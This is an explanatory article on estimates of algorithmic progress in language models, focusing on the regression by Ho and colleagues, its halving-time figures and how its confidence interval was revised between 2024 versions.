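# How out of date are estimates of algorithmic progress in language models?

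## What is being estimated, and from what evidence

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the amount of computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that learns to predict text. Training it means adjusting billions of numerical parameters to improve its predictions. Developers can get a better model by using more computation, or by improving the network design, training procedure and data so that the same amount of computation produces a better result. Estimates of algorithmic progress quantify the gain from these better methods. Most published estimates for language models come from researchers outside the companies that develop them, who study models that have already been released. These estimates vary widely, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites figures from 3 to 60 times less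 computation per year.

### Compute, loss and halving times

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a language model, a good approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass through the network and about four in the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

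Estimating progress also requires a measure of performance, and the most direct is loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually followed. Perplexity is the exponential of loss and is easier to picture. At a perplexity of 10, the predictions are on average as uncertain as an even choice among ten tokens. Loss is an attractive measure because it falls smoothly as training compute rises, a relationship researchers call a scaling law.

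Loss measured in pretraining, the text-prediction stage, doesn't capture the gains from later training. Developers now put much of their effort into this later training, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. An estimate that holds loss fixed can therefore give a different rate of progress from one that holds a test score fixed.

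Estimates use different measures of performance but define progress in the same way. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) count one algorithm as twice as good as another if it reaches the same result with half the compute. "Algorithm" is a loose term here, since most estimates also capture improvements in training data. For that reason, an essay published by Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a large public database of models, uses the term "software progress" instead. Its author suspects that better data accounts for most of the gain.

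Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some base year. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made an early calculation, which they called speculative. The largest training runs of 2018 used 300,000 times more compute than those of 2012, and efficiency at one image-recognition task rose 25-fold over the same period, which gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. This figure is meant to estimate how much more compute a developer would have needed to match the results of 2018 by scaling up the methods of 2012.

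Researchers express the pace of progress as a halving time or an annual efficiency factor, and either can be converted to the other. The halving time is how many months it takes to halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. The annual efficiency factor is the factor by which that compute falls in a year, and it equals 2^(12/h), where h is the halving time in months.

| Halving time | Annual efficiency factor | Factor after three years |
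|---|---|---|
| 25 months | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 16 months | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| 9 months | 2.5 | 16 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 23 |
| 4 months | 8 | 512 |
| 2 months | 64 | about 262,000 |

A one-month error in the halving time changes the annual factor little when progress is slow but a lot when it is fast. Shortening the halving time from 9 months to 8 raises the annual factor from about 2.5 to 2.8, while shortening it from 3 months to 2 raises it from 16 to 64.

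### Catch-up and frontier progress

The question of how fast algorithms improve can mean two things. One is how quickly the compute that others need to reproduce an ability falls once a leading model has it. The other is how much further better algorithms carry the best models, given the compute their developers have. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe an "access effect" and a "performance effect" that correspond closely to these. Greater efficiency lowers the investment needed to reach a given performance, and raises the performance that a given investment buys. They measure investment in dollars, so cheaper chips also contribute to both effects. If the whole curve of performance against compute shifted sideways by the same amount, a single number would answer both questions.

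Methods that reduce the compute needed to match an existing model may not help a developer surpass it. One example is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from and needed 3% of the compute, a more than thirtyfold saving. Distillation is of little use to a developer who wants to surpass the larger model, because it depends on a stronger model already existing.

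Estimates of algorithmic progress can differ widely even within one dataset, depending on which models are compared. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), the training compute of the smallest models that score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, falls 50-fold, from 10²³·¹ to 10²¹·⁴ FLOP. Among the leading models in the same data, scale explains most of the performance, and its share grew from 77% to 88% as their training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold. On this evidence, algorithms did not produce most of the best models' advance, despite the 50-fold reduction among small models.

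Catch-up figures start from the first model to reach an ability, so they also miss the algorithmic progress that made the ability reachable in the first place. Hernandez and Brown imagine scaling up DQN, a game-playing system from 2013, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo. They thought this could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute, if not more. Nobody ran that experiment, and no dataset includes the saving.

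Price is also different from algorithmic progress, although headlines often conflate the two. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The dollar cost can fall because hardware gets cheaper, even if the number of operations stays the same.

### Working backwards from released models

An AI company can measure its own algorithmic progress fairly directly. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the calculation with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It uses a scaling curve for its 2025 algorithms, drawn from models of different sizes, to estimate how much compute those algorithms would have needed to match the new model. If the answer is 10²⁶ FLOP, the new algorithms are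 about three times as efficient. The company can make this calculation as soon as the new model is finished.

Outsiders don't have the curve, so they have to infer how much compute the older methods would have needed from finished models by many developers, each trained with its own methods and at its own scale. According to Epoch AI, a model can be included in such an analysis only if it has an estimate of its training compute, a measure of its ability and a release date.

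The date is usually easy to find, but compute is often the hardest of the three. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, describe two ways to reconstruct it. One counts the operations in a forward and backward pass and multiplies by the number of passes, which for language models gives the 6ND formula. The other multiplies training time by the number of chips, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed actually achieved. Where developers did not report the fraction, Erdil and Besiroglu often assumed 0.3. Under that assumption, a thousand chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would perform about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in 30 days. If the actual fraction were 0.4, the true figure would be a third higher.

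Both methods need details that the leading companies usually keep secret for competitive reasons, and outside guesses can be wrong. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people had generally overestimated the compute behind the company's Claude models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he put most of the year's Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier. This upper limit is not enough for a regression, which needs a figure for each model. If outsiders overestimate the compute used for recent models, they will underestimate both the efficiency of those models and recent progress.

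Ability is also hard to measure because a test that separates the models of one year is usually too easy a few years later. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks saturate too quickly to show long trends. Loss does not saturate as quickly, but outsiders seldom see it for the leading models. By early December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both published internal measurements of it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, read OpenAI's graph as showing a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so. They also report that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says comparison between companies is difficult. Without the matching compute figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a falling loss comes from better algorithms or from bigger training runs.

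Few models have all three facts on record, so the uncertainty is large. Across the pretraining estimates that Epoch AI gathered, the error bars span about 1.1 to 300 times a year.

### The first estimates, from image recognition

The method was first used on image recognition. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, used AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks, as their fixed target. Its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the images in ImageNet, a standard collection. For most of the later designs, they trained open-source versions themselves, changing few settings, and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The most efficient, EfficientNet-b0 from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, with 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half the operations in each pass. At that rate,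 the compute required halved every 16 months. Hardware improving at the original rate of Moore's law would have gained a factor of 11 over the same period.

The rate differed for other tasks. The compute needed for machine translation halved about every 6 months over three years, though this estimate rests on far fewer data points. The AlexNet figure also depends on how long AlexNet was trained. It had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if training had stopped there, the estimated gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. This would lengthen the halving time by only about two months.

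Running old and new models side by side is about as close to a controlled experiment as this field gets, but it is expensive. Pilz and colleagues cite a cloud computing cost of at least $4.6 million to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, just once, and researchers would need many such runs.

Erdil and Besiroglu avoided the cost by using regression, which finds the equation that best fits a set of observations. They collected published results for over a hundred ImageNet models and fitted an equation in which accuracy depends on compute, the amount of training data and the year. After accounting for compute and data, they attributed the remaining improvement over time to algorithms. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. This means efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 per year, with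 an interval of 1.4 to 8.

The interval includes the earlier estimate of 16 months, so the two results are consistent. Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless expected to find faster progress, mainly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target by later standards. Early designs can reach an easy target with a moderate amount of extra compute, but may need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one. In their fitted model, the halving time was 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and 0.67 months at 88%. An estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress is therefore incomplete unless it states the level of performance it applies to.

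The regression also assumed a constant pace of progress, which matters for everything built on it. Erdil and Besiroglu had too few models to estimate a separate rate for each year, and they warned that their result was not evidence that the pace had been constant. Two years later, Ho and colleagues applied the general approach to language models and estimated a halving time of about 8 months.

### Why the present rate matters

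Forecasting is one reason people want a current figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could keep accelerating on its own with no additional hardware. The rate of efficiency progress, here mainly the efficiency of running models, accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the answer, more than all the other inputs together.

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, sets a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Such a threshold loosens without anyone amending it, because developers can train better models just below it as algorithms improve. Barnett considers a stricter regime that would prohibit training above a threshold, and argues that governments must lower the threshold once developers can train dangerous models below it. When that happens depends on both catch-up and frontier progress, because a model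 below the threshold may match an earlier leading model with less compute or become the new leader.

IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenfold cut, since June 2026. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every 8 months, algorithmic progress would offset that cut in a little over two years; if it halves every 2 months, in less than seven months. Whoever sets the threshold needs to know which rate is closer to today's, but the available evidence is older. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) cites an improvement of roughly 2 to 6 times a year from a 2024 study, which cannot have included models released after that year.

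## How a regression separates better algorithms from more compute

The first version of the language-model study by Ho and colleagues, from March 2024, gave a halving time of 8.4 months. Tadepalli still used that figure in October 2026, as one of four estimates of how fast efficiency improves. It comes from fitting one equation to published results for models from 2012 to 2023. The method needs so many years of data because of the form of that equation.

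### Adding time to a scaling law

Ho and colleagues started from a 2022 scaling law that researchers call the Chinchilla law, after a model from the same work:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having limited data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow. With β = 0.04, for example, doubling the data multiplies the third term by 2^(−0.04), which reduces it by about 2.7%.

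This law has no date in it, so it describes a fixed set of methods. Ho and colleagues added progress by assuming that, as methods improve, each parameter and each token does the work of more than one older parameter or token. The "effective" number of parameters is N·e^(α′(Y−Y₀)), where Y is the model's publication date in years, Y₀ is a reference year and α′ is the rate of improvement. Effective data grows in the same way at a rate β′. Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law gives

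L = E + A/N^(α_param) · e^(−α_year(Y−Y₀)) + B/D^(β_data) · e^(−β_year(Y−Y₀))

Here α_param and β_data are the old exponents under new names. The new coefficients, α_year and β_year, are the yearly rates at which the two terms shrink when the model's size and dataset stay the same. Fitting the equation means choosing the constants that bring its predicted losses as close as possible to the measured ones.

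The halving times follow from the fitted constants. Suppose a developer halves the number of parameters. The parameter term then grows by a factor of 2^(α_param). Over T years, better algorithms shrink the same term by a factor of e^(−α_year·T). The two changes cancel when α_year·T = α_param·ln 2, so the halving time for parameters is

T_N = (α_param / α_year) · ln 2

and, by the same reasoning, the halving time for data is

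T_D = (β_data / β_year) · ln 2

Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two savings multiply. If the parameters and the data needed each halve every two years, the compute needed falls fourfold in two years, which means that it halves every year. In general,

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

where T_C is the halving time for compute.

Like the earlier regression on image recognition, the equation assumes a constant pace of progress. It also assumes that progress saves the same proportion of compute for a small model as for a large one.

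### The models and the choice of equation

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers, and ran 25 of the evaluations themselves. They measured performance by perplexity on three collections of text: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both made up of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older standard. Researchers had reported results on these collections for many years, so Ho and colleagues could compare early models with recent ones.

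The equation requires each model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and dataset size. All four were available for about 231 models, whose training compute spans more than eight orders of magnitude. Slightly under half of the models are transformers, the network design that has dominated language modelling since 2017, and most of the rest are older recurrent networks. Ho and colleagues excluded some kinds of model that they expected to scale differently, including distilled models and models that retrieve text from an outside source.

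Some papers contributed many models, such as the paper on OPT, a family of models from Meta, which supplied 14. Models from one paper share most of their methods, so counting each as independent evidence would make the result look more certain than it is. The main analysis therefore uses at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 more models.

There are many reasonable ways to write the equation. Algorithms might make better use of parameters, data or both. The three text collections might need separate constants, and the exponents might change over time. Ho and colleagues tried 15 forms, each with six strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients), for a total of 90 specifications. They compared these by leave-one-out cross-validation, in which they removed one model from the data, fitted the equation to the others, predicted the missing model's loss, and repeated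 this for every model.

The chosen form gives each text collection its own A and B and shares all the other coefficients. Its mean squared prediction error was 0.0486. One other form had a slightly lower error, 0.0485, but it needed two more parameters and produced a separate rate of progress for each collection. The chosen form drops E, which could not be estimated precisely from the data. Putting E back changed the halving time only slightly, to 8.8 months.

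Versions of the equation without any time terms had errors of 0.063 or more, so a model's date helps predict its loss. A version that replaced parameters and data with total compute fit badly, with an error above 0.72, and implied halving times of one to five months. That version assumes that every way of using the same compute is equally good, so a model with one parameter trained on 10²⁴ tokens would perform as well as one with 10¹² parameters trained on 10¹² tokens. Nobody trains one-parameter models, but the ratio of parameters to training data varies by more than five orders of magnitude across the models in the dataset. The equation therefore treats parameters and data separately, even though its purpose is to produce one number for compute.

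### From the fitted coefficients to 8.7 months

The first version of the paper gives these estimates for the four coefficients that determine the halving time:

| Coefficient | What it measures | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| α_param | Effect of more parameters | 0.068 | 0.045 to 0.127 |
| α_year | Yearly gain in the use of parameters | 0.004 | −0.058 to 0.032 |
| β_data | Effect of more data | 0.040 | 0.023 to 0.062 |
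| β_year | Yearly gain in the use of data | 0.036 | −0.002 to 0.080 |

For parameters, 0.068 divided by 0.004 is 17, and multiplying by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives a halving time of 11.8 years. For data, 0.040 divided by 0.036 is 1.11, which gives 0.77 years, or 9.2 months. The compute needed therefore halves 1/11.8 + 1/0.77 ≈ 1.38 times a year, or once every 8.7 months, which means efficiency improves by a factor of about 2.6 a year.

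The published figure of 8.4 months differs slightly because it is the median of 100 estimates, which Ho and colleagues got by refitting the equation to random resamples of their data (bootstrapping). They also used a second method, which gave a halving time of 8.6 months. They calculated how much the loss falls when a developer doubles compute and divides it optimally between parameters and data, and then how long better algorithms would take to produce the same fall.

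In the worked example, about 94% of the progress comes through the data term. The evidence is too weak to conclude that between 2012 and 2023 researchers learned to train models on far less text but hardly learned to make better use of parameters. The intervals for both yearly coefficients in the table include zero, so neither is statistically significant on its own. Part of β_year may also reflect better training data, which the equation cannot separate from better use of data.

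The estimate also depends on how D is defined. Ho and colleagues used the size of the dataset, so a model that went through its training text ten times has the same D as one that went through it once. When they instead counted every token processed, the halving time was 3.5 months if they left out models with no recorded number of passes, and 9.1 months if they assumed those models made a single pass.

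The yearly coefficients include the effect of anything that improved over time and has no term of its own in the regression. One example is context length, the amount of preceding text that a model can use when it predicts the next token. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that longer contexts lowered the loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. They suggest that this might itself count as algorithmic progress, though that is partly a matter of definition. Changes in how researchers prepare the test text and score the models are not progress, but they could still raise the estimate if they tended to favour newer models.

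### Compute and time rose together

The effects of better algorithms and more compute are hard to separate, mainly because newer models usually had both. Epoch AI, whose researchers led the study, plotted the 231 models by date and scale, and noted that it is unclear from the plot how much of the improvement comes from algorithms and how much from compute. The training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025).

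A simplified equation shows why this is a problem. Suppose that

ln L = c − a·ln C − b·t

where t is time in years, a is the effect of compute and b is the effect of better algorithms. The rate of algorithmic progress is b/a, because that is how fast ln C could fall each year with no change in the loss. Now suppose every developer follows the trend exactly, so that ln C rises by g each year. The logarithm of the loss then falls by a·g + b each year. The data reveal this total, but they contain nothing that would divide it into its two parts.

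This has a large effect on the halving time. In the table below, compute grows 4.1-fold a year and ln L falls by 0.12 a year (an invented figure). All three rows fit such data equally well.

| Effect of compute (a) | Effect of algorithms (b) | Annual efficiency factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.064 | 4.9 | 5.2 months |
| 0.05 | 0.049 | 2.7 | 8.4 months |
| 0.06 | 0.035 | 1.8 | 14.1 months |

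A modest error in *a* has a large effect because the calculation uses *a* twice. If *a* is too low, the calculation attributes too much of the improvement to algorithms and also overstates how much compute would be needed to achieve that improvement by scaling.

The middle row is close to the real case, since Ho and colleagues found loss falls roughly as C^(−0.05). An OpenAI scaling law from 2020 has almost the same exponent, about 0.048, but the Chinchilla exponent is much larger, around 0.3. Ho and colleagues think the range of their data may explain the difference. About 80% of their models with a known compute figure lie between roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and the two laws have similar slopes over that range, so the data give little basis for choosing between them.

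A regression can separate better algorithms from more compute only because some models depart from the trend of compute increasing over time. A university group may train a small model in 2022 with the latest methods, or a company may train an unusually large one early. Comparing the small 2022 model with one of the same size from five or six years earlier shows the effect of better algorithms over that period, with compute held constant. Fewer such comparisons are available when compute is more closely correlated with date.

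Correlation between the date and the logarithm of compute multiplies the variance of their estimated coefficients by the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. At r = 0 the factor is 1, so the variance is unchanged. At r = 0.9 it is about 5.3. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of observations, so a researcher would need 5.3 times as many models for the same precision. About 210 models would then be as informative about the effect of time as 40 models whose compute was uncorrelated with their date. At r = 0.95 the factor is about 10, and at r = 0.99 it is about 50.

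The full equation uses parameters and data instead of compute. This makes it no easier to separate better algorithms from more compute, and may make it harder, because parameters and data together predict a model's date at least as well as compute alone does.

The full equation also has two yearly coefficients, α_year for parameters and β_year for data, that depend on the same dates. To tell them apart, a regression needs models limited mainly by their size and others limited mainly by their data, at different times. The resampled fits don't separate them well. Resamples that give a higher α_year tend to give a lower β_year, so the two errors partly cancel in the sum, which was positive in about 95% of 1,000 resamples. Ho and colleagues could therefore report a statistically significant halving time for compute, even though their separate estimates for parameters and data were not significant.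 In the December 2024 version of the paper, after a second check of the data, α_year is −0.001, which would mean that the use of parameters had not improved at all.

### Why the data must span years

A longer data window makes the estimate of a yearly trend more precise. If models are spread evenly over the window, the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of models and to the square of the window's length. Cutting the window from eleven years to one, with everything else unchanged, would multiply the variance by 121. A researcher would then need about 28,000 models from a single year to match the precision of 231 models from eleven years.

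The scatter among individual models is also large compared with a year of progress. A mean squared error of 0.0486 means that the equation typically misses a model's loss by about 0.22, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.25 in perplexity. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%, so the typical error for one model is about twice the effect of a year of progress. The progress accumulated over a decade is much larger than the scatter.

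Much of this scatter comes from differences in training data and testing that have little to do with how well a model uses compute. For example, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, without increasing the amount of data, lowered its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. Splitting words into fragments lowered the perplexity of an otherwise unchanged recurrent network by about 30%. Either change affects the measured result as much as several years of average algorithmic progress.

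When Ho and colleagues tried to exclude the transformers, roughly half of the models remained. With less data, the central estimate of the halving time barely changed, to 8.8 months, but its 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time would mean that algorithms were getting worse, so the remaining data could not show whether they were improving.

Progress may also come in jumps, which the equation smooths into a constant yearly rate. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, or nearly two years of average progress. An estimate for a single year would depend heavily on whether an innovation that large occurred that year. An estimate for a long period averages such jumps with the slower years around them, so it describes the period as a whole better than it describes any one year, including the final one.

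The method is designed for periods of several years, and the paper describes it as "unable to give reliable fine-grained information, such as progress over shorter time scales". The paper does test for a single change of pace within the period, but the test is too weak to rule out a modest one. To measure the gain from a particular innovation, the paper recommends experiments instead.

### Ways around the problem

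The simplest alternative to the regression is to compare models that reached the same performance at different dates. Ho and colleagues tried this in an appendix and found a halving time of 5.9 months using only models that roughly matched GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. Models that matched Megatron-LM, another early transformer, gave 14.9 months, and models that matched Gopher, a larger one from DeepMind, gave 6.9. The estimate varied by a factor of 2.5 depending on the target. Few later models both matched a given target and had a known compute figure, so Ho and colleagues preferred the regression, which uses all the models at once.

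Another approach is to measure the effect of compute separately. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used families of models that a developer had trained with the same algorithms and data but at different sizes, so differences in performance within a family isolate the effect of compute. They then subtracted that effect from the improvement among leading models over time and attributed the rest to algorithms. The estimate of compute's effect does not use dates, so the correlation between date and compute does not bias it.

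The weakness of this approach is that only three families had enough data, all of them generations of Meta's Llama with four models each. On the paper's scale, capability rose by 0.18 per unit of ln C in the first generation, 0.20 in the second and 0.12 in Llama 3.1. Calculating the rate of progress requires dividing by this slope, just as the invented example required dividing by a. Uncertainty about the effect of compute therefore makes the rate of progress uncertain too, however many other models the dataset contains.

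Both approaches still depend on which models developers chose to train. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers may choose how much compute to use based on how good their algorithms are, which would bias the regression. Gundlach and colleagues question whether time is the right explanatory variable. If some innovations save more compute in larger training runs, the measured efficiency gain can grow from year to year because developers train larger models, even without new discoveries. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

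## The confidence interval and how it was revised

In March 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated the halving time at about 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. On 11 December 2024 they presented a new version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Its abstract still gives about 8 months, but the interval is now 2 to 22 months. As an annual efficiency factor, the range widened from 1.8–5.3 to 1.5–64. Most of the change comes from a decision about which kind of uncertainty to include in the headline interval. None of it comes from newer models, because both versions use models from 2012 to 2023.

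### How resampling produces an interval

Bootstrapping estimates how much a result depends on which models happened to be in the dataset. The researcher draws models from the dataset at random, putting each one back, until the new dataset is as large as the original. Some models appear in it twice or more, and about a third don't appear. The researcher then refits the equation to the new dataset, records the halving time and starts again. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the recorded halving times.

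Ho and colleagues did this 100 times, so the two or three most extreme fits at each end set the endpoints of the 95% interval. Another 100 draws could move those endpoints noticeably. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses 10,000 draws for the same kind of interval. More draws locate the endpoints more precisely, but they don't systematically narrow the interval because they add no evidence. Narrowing it would require more models or less scatter among them.

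The basic procedure also treats every model as independent evidence, even though the main analysis allows up to three models from one paper. Ho and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.45 between the errors of models from the same paper, so three such models provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. When they accounted for this correlation and included all the models from each paper, the March halving time was 8.1 months, with an interval of 2.9 to 13.8 months instead of 4.5 to 14.3.

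### One equation or many

Resampling with a fixed equation shows how the halving time varies with the choice of models, but not how it varies with the choice of equation. Ho and colleagues tried 90 specifications of the equation, and many of them predicted losses about equally well.

To include this uncertainty, they pooled the resampled halving times from several specifications and took percentiles of the combined set. In March they used the ten specifications with the lowest prediction errors. The pooled median was 7.8 months, close to the 8.4 months from the preferred form alone, but the interval was much wider, at 1.5 to 17.6 months.

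A pooled interval depends on which specifications the researcher includes, and each one counts equally. The March pool was less varied than it sounds. Judging by the prediction errors in the paper, the ten best specifications came from only five of the 15 forms, because several used the same equation and differed only in the penalty on large coefficients.

For the December version, Ho and colleagues changed the rule for choosing which equations to pool "to better represent cross-model uncertainty". They included each form of the equation once, with whichever penalty gave it the lowest error, except for one form that predicted losses about as badly as an equation with no algorithmic progress in it. The new pool better represents disagreement between equations, but it gives some worse-fitting forms the same weight as the best ones.

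### The published versions

The table lists the published figures. The annual factors are converted from the intervals in months, except in the last row, where they are the published numbers.

| Version | Estimate | Median (months) | Interval (months) | Level | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Preferred form | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 | 95% | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| March 2024 | Ten best specifications, pooled | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 | 95% | 1.6 to 256 |
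| March 2024 | Headline | about 8 | 5 to 14 | 95% | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| December 2024 | Preferred form | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 | 90% | 2.1 to 12 |
| December 2024 | Preferred form | 6.1 | 2.4 to 14.8 | 95% | 1.8 to 32 |
| December 2024 | Forms pooled | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 | 90% | 1.4 to 133 |
| December 2024 | Forms pooled | 7.5 | 0.9 to 24.6 | 95% | 1.4 to about 10,000 |
| December 2024 | Headline | about 8 | 2 to 22 | 90% | 1.5 to 64 |
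| February 2026 | Epoch AI's table | about 8 | 2 to 22 | "95%" | 1.5 to 64 |

The March headline, with its interval of 5 to 14 months, is based on the preferred form, while the December headline, with its interval of 2 to 22 months, is based on the pool. The pooled median hardly moved, from 7.8 months to 7.5, so the headline could stay at "approximately every 8 months". The preferred form's estimate fell more, from 8.4 months to 6.1. If Ho and colleagues had reported that estimate again in December, the headline would have been about 6 months, with a 95% interval of 2 to 15 months.

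Dividing the upper end of each interval by the lower end shows where the widening came from. In March, the ratio is 3.2 for the preferred form and about 12 for the pooled interval, which uses the same data. The December data and the broader pool raise it to 27. The December headline has a ratio of only 13 because it reports a 90% interval instead of a 95% one. The switch from one form to a pool is therefore the largest single step, and the lower confidence level hides much of the later widening.

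In the main text of the December version, Ho and colleagues call 1.7 to 22.5 months a 95% interval, but in the abstract and an appendix they call it a 90% interval. The 90% label must be correct, since another appendix gives 0.9 to 24.6 months as the 95% interval for the same pool. Epoch AI's table of February 2026 lists 3 times a year with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64, which converts to 2 to 22 months, so this interval seems mislabeled too. A true 95% interval would have an upper bound of about 10,000 times a year.

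That upper figure is implausible. Ho and colleagues write that there is reason to be sceptical of the fast end of both December intervals, and that they include it for transparency. If the compute needed had halved every 2 months from 2014 to 2023, it would have fallen by a factor of about 10¹⁶, compared with about 22,000 for a halving time of 7.5 months and 30 for 22 months. Even a factor of 22,000 is more than they directly observe anywhere in their data, though few early models were large enough to reveal such a gain.

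In all four 95% intervals for the preferred form and the pools, the slow end lies between 1.4 and 1.8 times a year, while the fast end ranges from 6 to about 10,000. The data therefore constrain the minimum pace of progress over those years fairly well, but constrain the maximum very little.

In May 2026, the summary of the study on Epoch AI's website still gave the older interval of 5 to 14 months. Other writers leave out the interval. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, quotes the 8 months beside two other estimates, equivalent to 6 and 7½ months. The revised interval around the 8-month estimate is 2 to 22 months, so the closeness of the three estimates is weak evidence that any of them is right.

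### Why the preferred estimate moved

Ho and colleagues say they changed their preferred estimate because they reviewed the data a second time and fixed the errors they found. They also say the effect was well within the uncertainty they had already reported, and 6.1 months is inside the March interval.

The interval describes how much the estimate would vary between different samples of models, but the revision used largely the same models with some corrected entries. Both versions contain 103 transformers and 127 other models. The estimate still moved by about one standard error, roughly as much as a new sample might typically have moved it. If the corrections caused this, errors in the records affected the estimate about as much as chance differences in which models were included.

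In the newer fit, the halving time for progress in the use of data fell from 9.2 months to 6.6, mostly because the estimated effect of having more data, β_data, fell from 0.040 to 0.030. The yearly gain in the use of data, β_year, barely changed, going from 0.036 to 0.038. The rate of progress depends on β_year divided by β_data, so it rises when β_data falls. If extra data helps less, it takes more data to match a year of better algorithms.

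The same shift appears in the checks that Ho and colleagues ran on alternative versions of the preferred form:

| Check | March median (months) | December median (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred form | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Irreducible loss E put back | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| Adjustment for vocabulary size | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Correlation within papers allowed for | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| All tokens processed, unknown cases dropped | 3.5 | 3.0 |
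| All tokens processed, one pass assumed if unknown | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Repeated passes count for less, unknown cases dropped | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Repeated passes count for less, one pass assumed if unknown | 9.2 | 5.8 |

Every median fell. In March, most of these checks agreed on 8 or 9 months, but they all used the same records, so their agreement was not evidence that the records were correct.

Direct comparisons between models of equal performance don't show the same speed-up. In the December version, the compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 11.7 months, and the compute needed to match ALiBi, another transformer, halved every 16.6 months. Both figures fall within the pooled 90% interval, as Ho and colleagues point out, but outside the preferred form's own 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Each comparison relies on a handful of models, so this doesn't refute the regression, but it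 is a reason not to treat the 6.1-month estimate as simply an improvement on the 8.4-month one.

In a note to the February 2026 table, Epoch AI reports that Parker Whitfill found a bug in the study's code and that it "didn't change the numbers very much". Epoch AI doesn't describe the bug, say when he found it or which published figures it affected, or link it to the fall from 8.4 months to 6.1. It attributes the wider interval to updated data, but that is only part of the explanation, because Ho and colleagues had also changed the pooling rule and moved the pooled interval into the headline.

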